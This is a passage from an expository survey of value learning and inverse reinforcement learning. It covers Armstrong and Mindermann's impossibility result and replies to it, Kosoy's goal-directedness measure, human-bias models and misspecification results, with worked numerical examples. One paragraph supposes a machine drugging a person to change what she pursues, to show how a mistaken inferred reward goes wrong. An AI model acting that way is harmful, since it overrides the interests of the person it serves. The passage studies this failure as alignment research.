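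One reviewer of an earlier draft noticed this gap. In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published, the reviewer wrote that the authors had not justified their assumption that a person's biases are complex even given her policy, and that the regret bound was essentially Everitt's. The reviewer later found the explanation of the assumption convincing, but it was not a proof.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts the theorems but thinks the three arguments give the conjecture very little support. He proposes the hypothesis that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, which is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. If so, the shortest program for the commuter's driving would contain her planner and her reward function. The indifferent planner would have to contain both, plus the instruction to ignore its input, so it would be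 slightly longer. A search from the shortest pair upwards would reach the sensible pair first.

Kokotajlo replies to the first argument that the sensible pair may be very long and still be the shortest available, since a brain's behaviour is complicated too. He adds that every way of generating a policy contains some information that the policy lacks, because many programs produce the same output. But this doesn't mean that every such program is longer than the shortest description of the policy.

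The disagreement is about whether *K*(*B* | π), in the inequality above, is small. If Kokotajlo is right, it is, because a short procedure can find someone's mistakes. The procedure searches for the shortest program that generates her behaviour, then compares what that program's planner does with what a perfect planner would do. Nobody could carry out that search, so the long failure to find a usable method is weak evidence about whether a short one exists.

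He also argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events *E* by laws *L* acting on initial conditions *C*, so that *L*(*C*) = *E*. This has degenerate pairs too. *C* could be an empty void and *L* a law that *E* happens, or *C* could be *E* itself and *L* a law that does nothing. Each pair is only slightly longer than the shortest description of *E*. If the reasoning worked, simplicity could not identify the laws of physics either, and most philosophers of science would want a better argument before accepting that.

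### Whether wants are like laws of physics

Armstrong replied that physicists mainly need predictions, so theories that always make the same predictions serve them equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity requires. A physicist can calculate an orbit without ruling out the angels. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different outcomes if a machine maximises them.

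Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose someone asks whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have caused a disaster. If the only law is that *E* happens, then *E* happens whatever the initial conditions, so the answer is no. For questions like this, physicists need the right split as much as value learners do.

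A commenter on the exchange pointed out that, even with this answer, finding a person's planner differs from finding the laws of physics. The laws of physics operate at every moment, so any record of events contains a huge number of examples of the same law acting on different conditions. A learner sees a person's planner act on only one reward function, her own. To find the planner in the same way, the learner would have to see what she would do if she wanted other things.

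Watching many people who shared a planner but wanted different things would help somewhat. It would rule out the indifferent planner, which cannot produce different policies from the same zero reward. The greedy planner would still fit the behaviour, because each person could have a reward function that rewards exactly what that person does.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the essay on ambitious value learning, made a more basic objection. He accepted that simplicity alone might fail to find a split of physics that answers such questions. If it succeeded, he thought, that would be because the world really runs on simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions. But he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe her genes and experiences, or some arrangement of brain circuits that nobody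 has thought of, and it need not have one part for wants and another for planning.

Kokotajlo partly agrees with this. He denies that the paper shows simplicity to be insufficient, but he suspects that it is. He thinks a better theory of the mind will probably have many components, and people will have to debate which of them a machine should respect and which it should improve on. His criticism of the paper's arguments seems right, but Shah's reason for expecting the conclusion to be true also seems right.

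### How many bits separate the explanations

Shah also argued that if *N* ways of splitting a policy have similar lengths, the chance that the sensible one is the shortest is about 1 in *N*. Kokotajlo replied that small differences in length still matter. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory produces another of similar length, but a learner that prefers short theories will still choose the original, since otherwise simplicity would be useless for choosing between theories in any domain.

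The 2^−K prior lets us compare these positions. All of the pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, so data never change the odds between them, which depend only on the prior.

| Length of the sensible pair | Odds against one rival | Odds against 1,000 such rivals together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits shorter than each rival | About a million to one in favour | About 1,000 to one in favour |
| 2 bits shorter | 4 to one in favour | 250 to one against |
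| 20 bits longer | About a million to one against | About a billion to one against |

Kokotajlo's reply works if each twist adds 20 bits, and Shah's worry is justified if each adds 2 and there are many of them. The theorems don't determine which is the case, since they only bound the gap by a constant that depends on the language. If the conjecture is right and describing a person's biases takes thousands of extra bits, the sensible pair has practically no weight.

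The reversed pair is less dangerous than it looks if the machine averages over its hypotheses. Suppose it gives the commuter's real reward function a probability of 0.8 and the opposite one 0.2, which are odds of 4 to 1, or a difference of 2 bits. A plan worth *V* by her real reward function then has an expected value of 0.8*V* − 0.2*V* = 0.6*V*, so the plan that is best for her still ranks first. If the reversed pair were the shorter one by 2 bits, the odds would be reversed and the machine would work against her.

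Other rivals can lead to harm even at a much lower probability. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can change what a person pursues, for instance by drugging her. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 50 points, while drugging her is worth 49.8 by her real reward function but 100 by the goal she pursues afterwards. If the machine gives 1% probability to the hypothesis that drugged people really want what they pursue, drugging her has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3, which is more than the 50 for leaving her alone. A pair could have that probability if it were less than 7 bits longer than the sensible one.

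Armstrong acknowledges that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three bad pairs in the table, but he expects other pairs, almost as bad, to take their place. He made the same point in the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an earlier statement of the argument, where he argued that anyone who kept excluding bad pairs until only the sensible one was left would have specified it by hand. A commenter objected that one example can exclude a large share of the candidates at once. Somebody who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich probably does not want to stab himself. That is true, but it assumes that people usually do what they want, which is the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs.

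### What Alice's algorithm reveals

All of this concerns what people do, so a machine might still find out more by examining how they decide. The paper's example, which *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* credits to Xavier O'Rourke, is a poker player called Alice who has to call or fold. Only one possible pair of cards could beat her hand, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

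| | Judges by the cards, so expects to win | Judges by Bob's confidence, so expects to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

Alice calls, which rules out two of the four combinations but doesn't show what she believes or what she wants. Asking her may not help, because people often have reasons to lie about both poker strategy and attraction.

Now suppose that Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both versions call in this situation, but the first is clearly trying to win and the second to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as an example of how an algorithm can reveal wants that actions do not. The example is consistent with their theorems,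 which apply to a learner that knows only the policy.

The programs are easy to interpret because their variables have helpful names, such as "P_win", which neurons lack. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers a number in Alice's program that rises when Bob seems confident. It might be an estimate of how good his cards are or, if Alice thinks he tends to bluff, how bad they are. A reader who chose the wrong interpretation would get her wants backwards. How the number changes would be better evidence. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, and changes sensibly with Alice's own hand, it is probably a forecast of who will win.

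The same problem arises when an agent is bad at something. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which word on the table it refers to. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York" because her model of how Bob associates words is wrong. Suppose the model gets worse with every game. She might be a poor player, or she might be trying to lose. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests looking at which part of her program the model belongs to. If it is part of a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, she is probably trying to understand him and failing.

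Even a fully legible algorithm can leave open what an agent values. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then another until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch might force the agent to act against its wishes, free it to follow them, or change what it wishes for. A brain has far more structure to use as evidence, but it also contains models of other people. When Alice imagines what Bob hopes for, her brain represents his hopes as well as her own, and a machine would have to avoid mistaking his for hers.

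### How people read each other

People often infer correctly what others want in everyday life. An observer says what someone wants, the person agrees, and the observer's predictions come true. This seems to refute the argument that the shortest explanation of behaviour leaves the values open.

Armstrong's explanation is that people share the assumptions they need. He suggests that everyone has roughly the same "empathy module" *E*, which estimates preferences, and a prediction module that uses those estimates to forecast behaviour. If *h* is what Kate has done and *ȟ* is what she knows of her own deliberations, then for two observers, Harry and Jane,

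$$E_{\text{Harry}}(h) \approx E_{\text{Jane}}(h) \approx E_{\text{Kate}}(\check{h})$$

Harry and Jane agree because their modules are alike, and Kate agrees with both because she applies a similar module to herself. The forecasts are good because the two modules evolved together. On this account, the modules supply assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and behaviour alone cannot supply them.

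These assumptions are easy to overlook. In the poker example, Alice's behaviour alone would not show what she wants even if we saw more of her life, such as how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she tells her closest friends. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that an agent could want only Bob and yet behave, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants only money. When we dismiss this possibility because no human being is like that, we are using what we already assume about human beings.

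One of Kokotajlo's commenters suggested that degenerate pairs conflict with what people say, for example that they would be exercising if they were more rational. Armstrong answered that saying this is also behaviour. The indifferent planner produces the statement along with everything else the person does, so a machine needs a further assumption before it can treat the statement as true.

Another commenter thought the theorem showed less than it seems to, because similar reasoning would prove that computers have no files. Nothing in a computer's physics marks certain patterns of charge as a file, and one could always describe the machine without files. But files are still a useful way to describe what it does, and values might be a useful way to describe people. This is a good reason not to conclude that people have no values. The analogy doesn't settle which description a machine should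 use, though, and somebody still has to specify what counts as opening a file.

Programmers often supply such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong describes a team that trains a program to detect clickbait. They collect articles that people click on but, in the programmers' opinion, do not really want to read, and then adjust the program until its results look right. At each step they are adding their own judgements about what other people want, though it may feel like debugging. Armstrong does not object to this where most people would agree with those judgements.

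*Figuring out what Alice wants* calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could extract the assumptions that people share and apply them to anyone. A commenter objected that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting the values themselves, since the method people use to read each other is also hidden in the brain and just as open to reinterpretation. Armstrong agreed, but did not think the problem was insoluble. He proposed looking for the mental models in which people label some outcomes as better than others. This proposal again assumes that those labels show what people want.

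The shared modules differ somewhat between cultures, and Armstrong expects them to work only in fairly typical situations. He considers the characters of *Star Trek* more typical in this sense than the people of seventh-century China, because the characters are only slight variations on modern humans. He thinks our ability to read people would start to fail if they could redesign their own minds or merge with machines.

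## Scores that favour goals simpler than the behaviour they explain

Armstrong and Mindermann score an explanation by the combined length of its planner and reward function, and the degenerate pairs score about as well as any. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, also favours simplicity, but she counts an agent as pursuing a goal only if the goal is much shorter than the shortest policy that would achieve it as well as the agent does.

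### Kosoy's measure

In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ satisfies

$$\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U] \quad\text{then}\quad K(\pi') \ge K(U) + D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g$$

The first condition means that π′ does at least as well as π at *U*, on average, if the beliefs ζ are right. *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior, and *D*_KL is a penalty in bits for beliefs that differ from that prior. Kosoy includes the penalty because otherwise one could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent expects disaster if it does anything else. Any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least *g* bits longer than the goal and the penalty together.

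Suppose a maze has 200 forks, with two ways to go at each and only one route out, and a woman walks to the exit without a wrong turn. Listing her turns takes 200 bits. If "reach the exit" takes 30 bits and we treat her beliefs as known, this goal scores 200 − 30 = 170. The table compares it with the goals from the degenerate pairs and with the negated goal, assuming the policy "always turn left" takes 10 bits.

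| Proposed goal | Bits for the goal | Bits for the shortest policy that does as well | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the exit | 30 | 200 | 170 |
| Nothing (zero reward) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Make exactly these turns | 215 | 200 | −15 |
| Avoid exactly these turns | 217 | 10 | −207 |
| Stay away from the exit | 32 | 10 | −22 |

Every policy does equally well under the zero reward, so "always turn left" does as well as the woman's route through the maze. If the goal is to make exactly the turns she made, only her route earns the full reward, but the goal has to list every turn, which cancels the gain. If the goal is to avoid those turns, she fails at every fork, and a policy that ignores the maze does better. "Always turn left" also does better than she does at staying away from the exit, because it leads to a dead end.

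A commenter objected that a short wrapper turns any policy into a reward function, so the policy can never be much longer than that reward. Kosoy agreed, and said this was why her measure rejects such rewards in favour of others much shorter than the policy.

The score of 170 is correct only if no program shorter than the list of turns gets her out. But a program could contain the layout of the maze and try routes until one worked. If that program were 120 bits long, the score would fall to 90. One version of Kosoy's measure therefore adds the base-2 logarithm of the computing time to the program's length. Trying 2²⁰⁰ routes then adds 200 bits, which gives the list of turns the lower total again. In an ordinary maze that a computer can solve in a million steps, the search would add only about 20 bits and the score would be about 110. A goal therefore scores highly when it has a short description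 but achieving it takes a long program or a lot of computing time.

### What the score assumes

The new score excludes all four bad explanations without anyone having to list a person's biases. It does this by restricting the planner, since only goals that the agent achieves well can score highly. But the woman's route doesn't prove that she wanted to get out of the maze, because someone who wanted to stay and misjudged every fork would have walked the same way. Kosoy's measure gives this explanation a low score because it is based on the normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

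Armstrong and Mindermann set aside languages rigged to make the sensible pair short. Kosoy's score is likewise designed to escape their result, but it is a short, general rule, while a rigged language would have to contain the answer for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for simple normative assumptions, and Kosoy's rule is one.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a similar idea to decide whether a system has a goal. They compare explaining its behaviour as that of an agent, which takes the best action for its goal except for random errors at some rate ε, with explaining it as that of a device, which simply reacts to its inputs. In the general theory, a goal that takes *ℓ* bits to describe can have a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. They say a thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when it is cold" is about as short as "keep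 the temperature near the setting". The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its enormous list of weights.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each an equally likely goal. A device could base its next move only on its last move and what was in front of it. The table shows their results converted into the number of bits needed to encode the moves.

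| Behaviour | Bits if it is a device | Bits if it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 (133 if agents cannot switch goals) |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

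The goal of the triangle that took 66 steps was still clear despite many inefficient moves, which is encouraging for value learning. The odds were about 100,000 to one in favour of the triangle being an agent.

This method does not fully exclude the negated goal, though. Orseau and colleagues average over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, which includes agents that are nearly always wrong. With only two actions at each step, their formula would give the same score to a system that always took the better action for a goal and one that always took the worse. With four directions the problem is smaller, because avoiding the best one still leaves three to choose from. Limiting ε to less than one half would remove the symmetry, but it would require assuming some competence, as Kosoy does.

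### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues *U* than by guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here *d*ₜ is the action in state *s*ₜ, *n* is the number of available actions, and π_β is a policy that favours actions with higher expected utility, more strongly as β grows, and acts at random when β = 0. In the paper's example, a mouse can run towards some cheese or away from it. If it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for wanting cheese, and if it always does, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

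A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. Because β can be negative, the measure gives a goal and its negative the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. That brings back the assumption that agents tend to get what they want. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives worse-than-random performance a negative score and compares performance with what an agent's abilities allow, so an agent that measures blocks badly can still count as fully committed to building a tower. But this works only if researchers already know the goal and can test the abilities separately.

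MacDermott and colleagues also tried to find the goal of an agent on a small grid, where wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. When the reward covered four goal squares, an agent following the best policy scored 18.9 for the true reward, but 35.4 for the best utility function the search found. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better. A learner using this method might conclude that someone who would be happy in any café wants only the one on her street.

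The gap widened when the agent chose a random move 10% of the time, with a score of 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the one the search found. This is probably because π_β makes harmful errors less often than harmless ones, while the agent was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else.

More recent work has mostly looked at language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a model navigating to a goal on a grid chose the best move less often when the grid was larger, had more obstacles or placed the goal further away. Poor performance can therefore mean that a goal is hard to reach, not that the agent lacks it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. Orseau and colleagues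 treat their probabilities as relative to an observer's prior. A value learner could do the same if people agreed on the prior.

### Kosoy's plan for learning a user's goals

Kosoy wants to use her measure to build a machine that pursues its user's goals. *PreDCA*, a summary of an early version of the plan, gives the probability that an agent with policy π has the utility function *U* as

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P_{\pi'}\left[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\right]}$$

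where the bottom line is the chance that a random policy π′ does at least as well. In the maze, a random route has a 2^−200 chance of reaching the exit, so that goal has a weight of 2¹⁷⁰, while staying away from the exit has a weight of at most 2^−32.

Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" explains this more simply than a list of the four. Suppose the basket holds 20 things, five of them red. A random picker would take four red things about once in 969 tries, and these four in this order about once in 116,280. The picker is 120 times less likely to match the exact list, so the list scores better only if describing it takes fewer than 7 bits more than describing "pick red things".

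The full plan, which Kosoy now calls Physicalist Superimitation, works roughly as follows:

1. For each hypothesis about the world, the machine finds the agents in it.
2. It identifies its user among the agents that could have prevented it from existing, by looking for one in close causal contact with it. *PreDCA* adds that the agent's score should be in the human range.
3. It infers the user's utility function from the user as they were before the machine started, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.
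4. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using the inferred user's goals under each hypothesis.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy acknowledges a difficulty with the third step. The machine can probably infer goals almost perfectly only from an almost perfect agent, who would not need its help. With a less capable user, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of the machine pursuing them better than the user could. Kosoy suggests giving the machine an advantage such as faster hardware, but has not shown that the advantage would be large enough. She also conjectured that two utility functions for which the same ideal policy is optimal must be nearly equivalent. This is false as stated, but she thinks other versions might be true.

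The plan was still informal in 2023. In an undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls it "one candidate approach" and lists other parts of the theory as her group's main focus. The two papers she announced in 2025 are also about learning theory, not inferring people's goals.

### Trying the scores on people

People often want several things at once. Orseau and colleagues' method can handle someone who switches goals, as long as they do so rarely. If someone consistently trades speed against safety, a single utility function can represent both. Inconsistent trade-offs are harder to represent. Kosoy prefers to start by treating a person as one agent and to extend the theory only if that clearly fails. She also suggests that several agents within one person might cooperate so well that they behave like one.

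Habits might count as devices. The triangle that turned at walls looked as if it wanted to avoid them, but a simple reaction explained its moves in less than half as many bits as a goal did. A learner could similarly conclude that someone who drives to her old house after moving is following a habit. However, Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav doubts that habits explain as much of daily life as researchers assume. He argues that even brushing one's teeth involves concurrent goals and interruptions that nobody could have fully prepared for.

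A learner can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final goal *T* only through intermediate variables *S*, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards *S* as towards *T*. Someone who works only to support her family, and affects their welfare only through her pay, will look at least as interested in the pay as in their welfare. Favouring simple goals may make this worse, because "earn money" is probably shorter than a description of her family's welfare. The learner would need to see situations in which higher pay would not make her family better off, such as a well-paid job that kept her away from home.

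Systematic bias is the most serious problem. Kosoy attributes irrationality mainly to limited computing power or information, or to noise. Soto expects the preference for simple goals to leave biases out, because a goal that includes them should be more complex. But whether it does depends on how many choices the bias explains. Suppose the commuter faces 1,000 situations, each with two ways to drive, and every wrong turn delays her equally. She takes the quicker way in 950, and in the other 50 she is tired and drives past her exit. The probability that a random driver would do at least as well at getting home quickly is about 2^−718. If the goal of getting home quickly takes 100 bits, its weight is about 2⁶¹⁸.

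Adding the clause "but drive past the exit when tired" makes the goal 15 bits longer. Her driving achieves this goal perfectly, and a random driver would do as well with a probability of 2^−1000, so the goal's weight is 2⁸⁸⁵. The learner would be almost certain that she wants to miss her exit when tired. The version of the measure that compares lengths does not solve this, because the clause lengthens the shortest successful policy by about as much as it lengthens the goal.

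Kosoy points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and act differently once they learn about it. The commuter might start setting an alarm if someone told her about the missed exits. But the learner could fit that change too by adding "unless someone has pointed it out" to the goal, which would make the goal perhaps another 15 bits longer.

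## Adding assumptions about human error

Kosoy's measure doesn't allow for regular mistakes, so it treats the commuter's missed exits as something she wants. Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour instead start with a model of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann found that any such learner needs a normative assumption, and this model supplies it. Two learners with different models can therefore infer different wants from the same person's behaviour.

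### Random error

The most common model treats mistakes as random but makes costly ones rare. The probability that a person in state *s* takes action *a* is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q(s,a)* is the value of taking action *a* and choosing well afterwards. β plays the same role as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure and is unrelated to the discount factor in the first section's formula. Choices are random when β is 0 and nearly perfect when it is large. With β = 1 and two options, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95% if it is worth 3 more. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality.

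The formula works well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust report that a 2008 model from this family, fitted to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a separate test set. Assuming that β is positive also rules out the reversed explanations from the previous sections, in which people reliably do what they hate.

But the formula doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. Economists derive it by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, for reasons that an observer only partly sees. The commuter might take the slow road one evening to look at a house for sale, which would not be a mistake under this assumption. For a single choice, the formula gives the same probabilities whether people make mistakes or act on reasons the observer can't see.

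### Named biases

Random error also poorly describes people who repeat the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their solution was to write particular biases into the model. Their simulated agents can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and can be biased towards the present. An agent with present bias multiplies a reward that is *d* steps away by

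$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger *k* means a stronger bias. If *k* = 1 and a step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, it takes the $100.

Some of these agents are naive and don't foresee such reversals. A naive agent that prefers a vegetarian café takes the shortest route there, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences predicts that it would give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learner starts with equal weight on a range of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, then updates them all together from the agent's movements.

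In one test, the agent ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the long route. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A learner that did not allow for present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. This narrow majority is weak evidence that people reason as the model does.

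The other experiments support the model better. In one, 120 people had seen the agent choose the café before and knew that it was well informed. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, people without this background wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model agreed with them on the three most likely explanations. Still, a learner that takes human judges as its standard will also adopt their opinions about what counts as a temptation. Evans and colleagues made finding another standard a priority for later work.

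### Learning the biases from data

Someone who writes biases in by hand has to know what they are. In 2019 Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested whether biases could be learned from behaviour instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to stand in for the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the demonstrator had. They still needed an assumption, because behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward. In one version they gave the learner the rewards for some tasks, and in the other they initially assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

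In their experiments with simulated demonstrators, learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy worsened the inferences far more than learning the planner improved them. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what is known about human biases.

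Much of the later work is in that middle ground. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes models that infer each person's discount rate, the limits of their attention or how many steps ahead they plan. The Google Maps model from the first section instead used a single planning depth for everyone, and its route predictions were at least as accurate with a ten-step limit as with no limit.

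### What a smoker wants

Suppose a man smokes on 90% of the occasions when he could. If his errors are random and β = 1, smoking must be worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 more to him than abstaining. But suppose instead that smoking gives him 3 points of pleasure now and 5 points of harm later, and that he gives the later harm a weight of only 0.16. He then chooses as if smoking were worth 3 − 0.16 × 5 = 2.2, so he again smokes 90% of the time, even though smoking is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to him when the harm is counted in full.

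Other accounts fit just as well:

| Account of the smoker | Value that drives the choice | Value with pleasure and harm counted in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random error only | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Gives the future a weight of 0.16 | 3 − 0.16 × 5 = 2.2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Thinks the harm is 0.8 when it is 5 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Gives the future a weight of 0.1, but the harm is small | 2.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.2 | 2.3 − 1 = 1.3 |

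A machine that accepted the first account would keep him supplied with cigarettes. Under the second it might help him avoid shops that sell them, and under the third it would tell him about the harm. The fourth account also includes a strong present bias, but in it smoking is good for him overall. So even if a learner is told that he is biased towards the present, it can't determine from the 90% whether he would be better off if he quit.

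More observations would help distinguish some of these accounts. Suppose he had to decide two steps in advance whether to smoke. He would still choose to smoke 90% of the time under the random-error account, or if he merely underestimates the harm. Under the formula of Evans and colleagues, a weight of 0.16 for harm one step away means *k* = 5.25. Two steps in advance, smoking is worth 3/11.5 − 5/16.75 = −0.04, and the probability that he chooses it falls to 49%, which would be easy to distinguish from 90%. The fourth account is harder to rule out because it predicts 52%, and a learner would need around 2,000 such choices to distinguish that reliably from 49%.

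Even if the learner has seen all these choices and knows that the smoker smokes when a cigarette is in front of him but prefers to abstain when he decides in advance, it still has to choose between 2.2 and −2. If the discount belongs to the planner, it is a bias, and his real interest is −2. If it belongs to the reward function, he simply wants pleasure now more than he wants to avoid harm later, and he is right to smoke. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, including what he says about it, so no observation can decide between them. Most people would probably choose −2 if the smoker wishes he could quit, but that choice relies on a judgement about which of his wishes should count.

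### What happens when the model is wrong

Every model of human error is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong it can be before the inferred reward misleads. In their framework, the person's behaviour comes from the true reward *R* through some process *g*, while the learner assumes a different process *f*. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward *R′* for which

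$$f(R') = g(R)$$

They then ask whether *R′* has the same best policies as *R* or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no misspecification. The random-error model is much more robust, because it finds the best policies as long as the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. That condition holds for a great deal of careless behaviour, but not for the smoker if his true interest is −2, or for the commuter if she usually misses her exit when she is tired.

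Under the stricter test, which requires getting the whole ranking right, the random-error model can be wrong only about β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for maximum causal entropy, a related model in which the person trades reward against randomness. That model can be wrong only about the weight on randomness.

The standard models all fail if they are given a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. In the smoking example, suppose a learner is given the correct pleasure of 3 but weights the smoker's future at 0.5 instead of 0.16. To explain his behaviour, it must infer a harm of 1.6, since 3 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.2, which makes smoking worth 1.4 to him overall. Any assumed weight above about 0.27 makes this overall value positive.

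These results only cover whether the inferred reward is right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error. To compare two reward functions, they remove the parts of each that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescale what is left to a standard length, and take half the distance between the results. This gives 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

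For example, two people who smoke 51% and 49% of the time behave almost identically, but the random-error formula gives smoking a value of +0.04 for the first and −0.04 for the second. After rescaling, these values are exact opposites, and the distance between them is 1. This also suggests that the measure can exaggerate the danger, because the formula implies that neither person cares much whether they smoke. But the smoker in the earlier example cares a lot, and a moderate error about discounting was enough to reverse the conclusion in that case.

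### Economists' conditions

Economists usually make their assumptions explicit. Rawat and Rust set out conditions that are together sufficient to recover a person's rewards from behaviour. The person's beliefs about what will happen must match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. The researcher must already know the discount factor and the reward for one action in each state. The earlier example had 400 unknown rewards but only 300 free numbers in the policy. Knowing one reward in each of the 100 states leaves 300 unknown rewards, equal to the number of free numbers.

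One team that studied readers of serial fiction, for example, set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. The model can fit the behaviour perfectly even if such an assumption is wrong, because a researcher can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the smoker, this gives −0.1 for smoking and −2.3 for abstaining. The difference is still 2.2, but the reward no longer counts the harm separately. If doctors found a way to prevent the harm, this reward would predict that he still smokes 90% of the time, whereas the second account in the table predicts 95%.

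Observing people in different environments can replace the assumption about known rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough if the consequences of actions differ sufficiently between them and the person follows the random-error formula in both. They also cite field experiments in which models fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave, which is good evidence that the assumptions can be accurate enough for prediction. But they report relatively little work on people who are not fully rational, or on whether such people choose badly because they cannot find the best option or because they have false beliefs.

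### People who are still learning

A different problem is that people often discover what they like by trying things. A film service might watch someone sample every genre before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from such behaviour under two assumptions.

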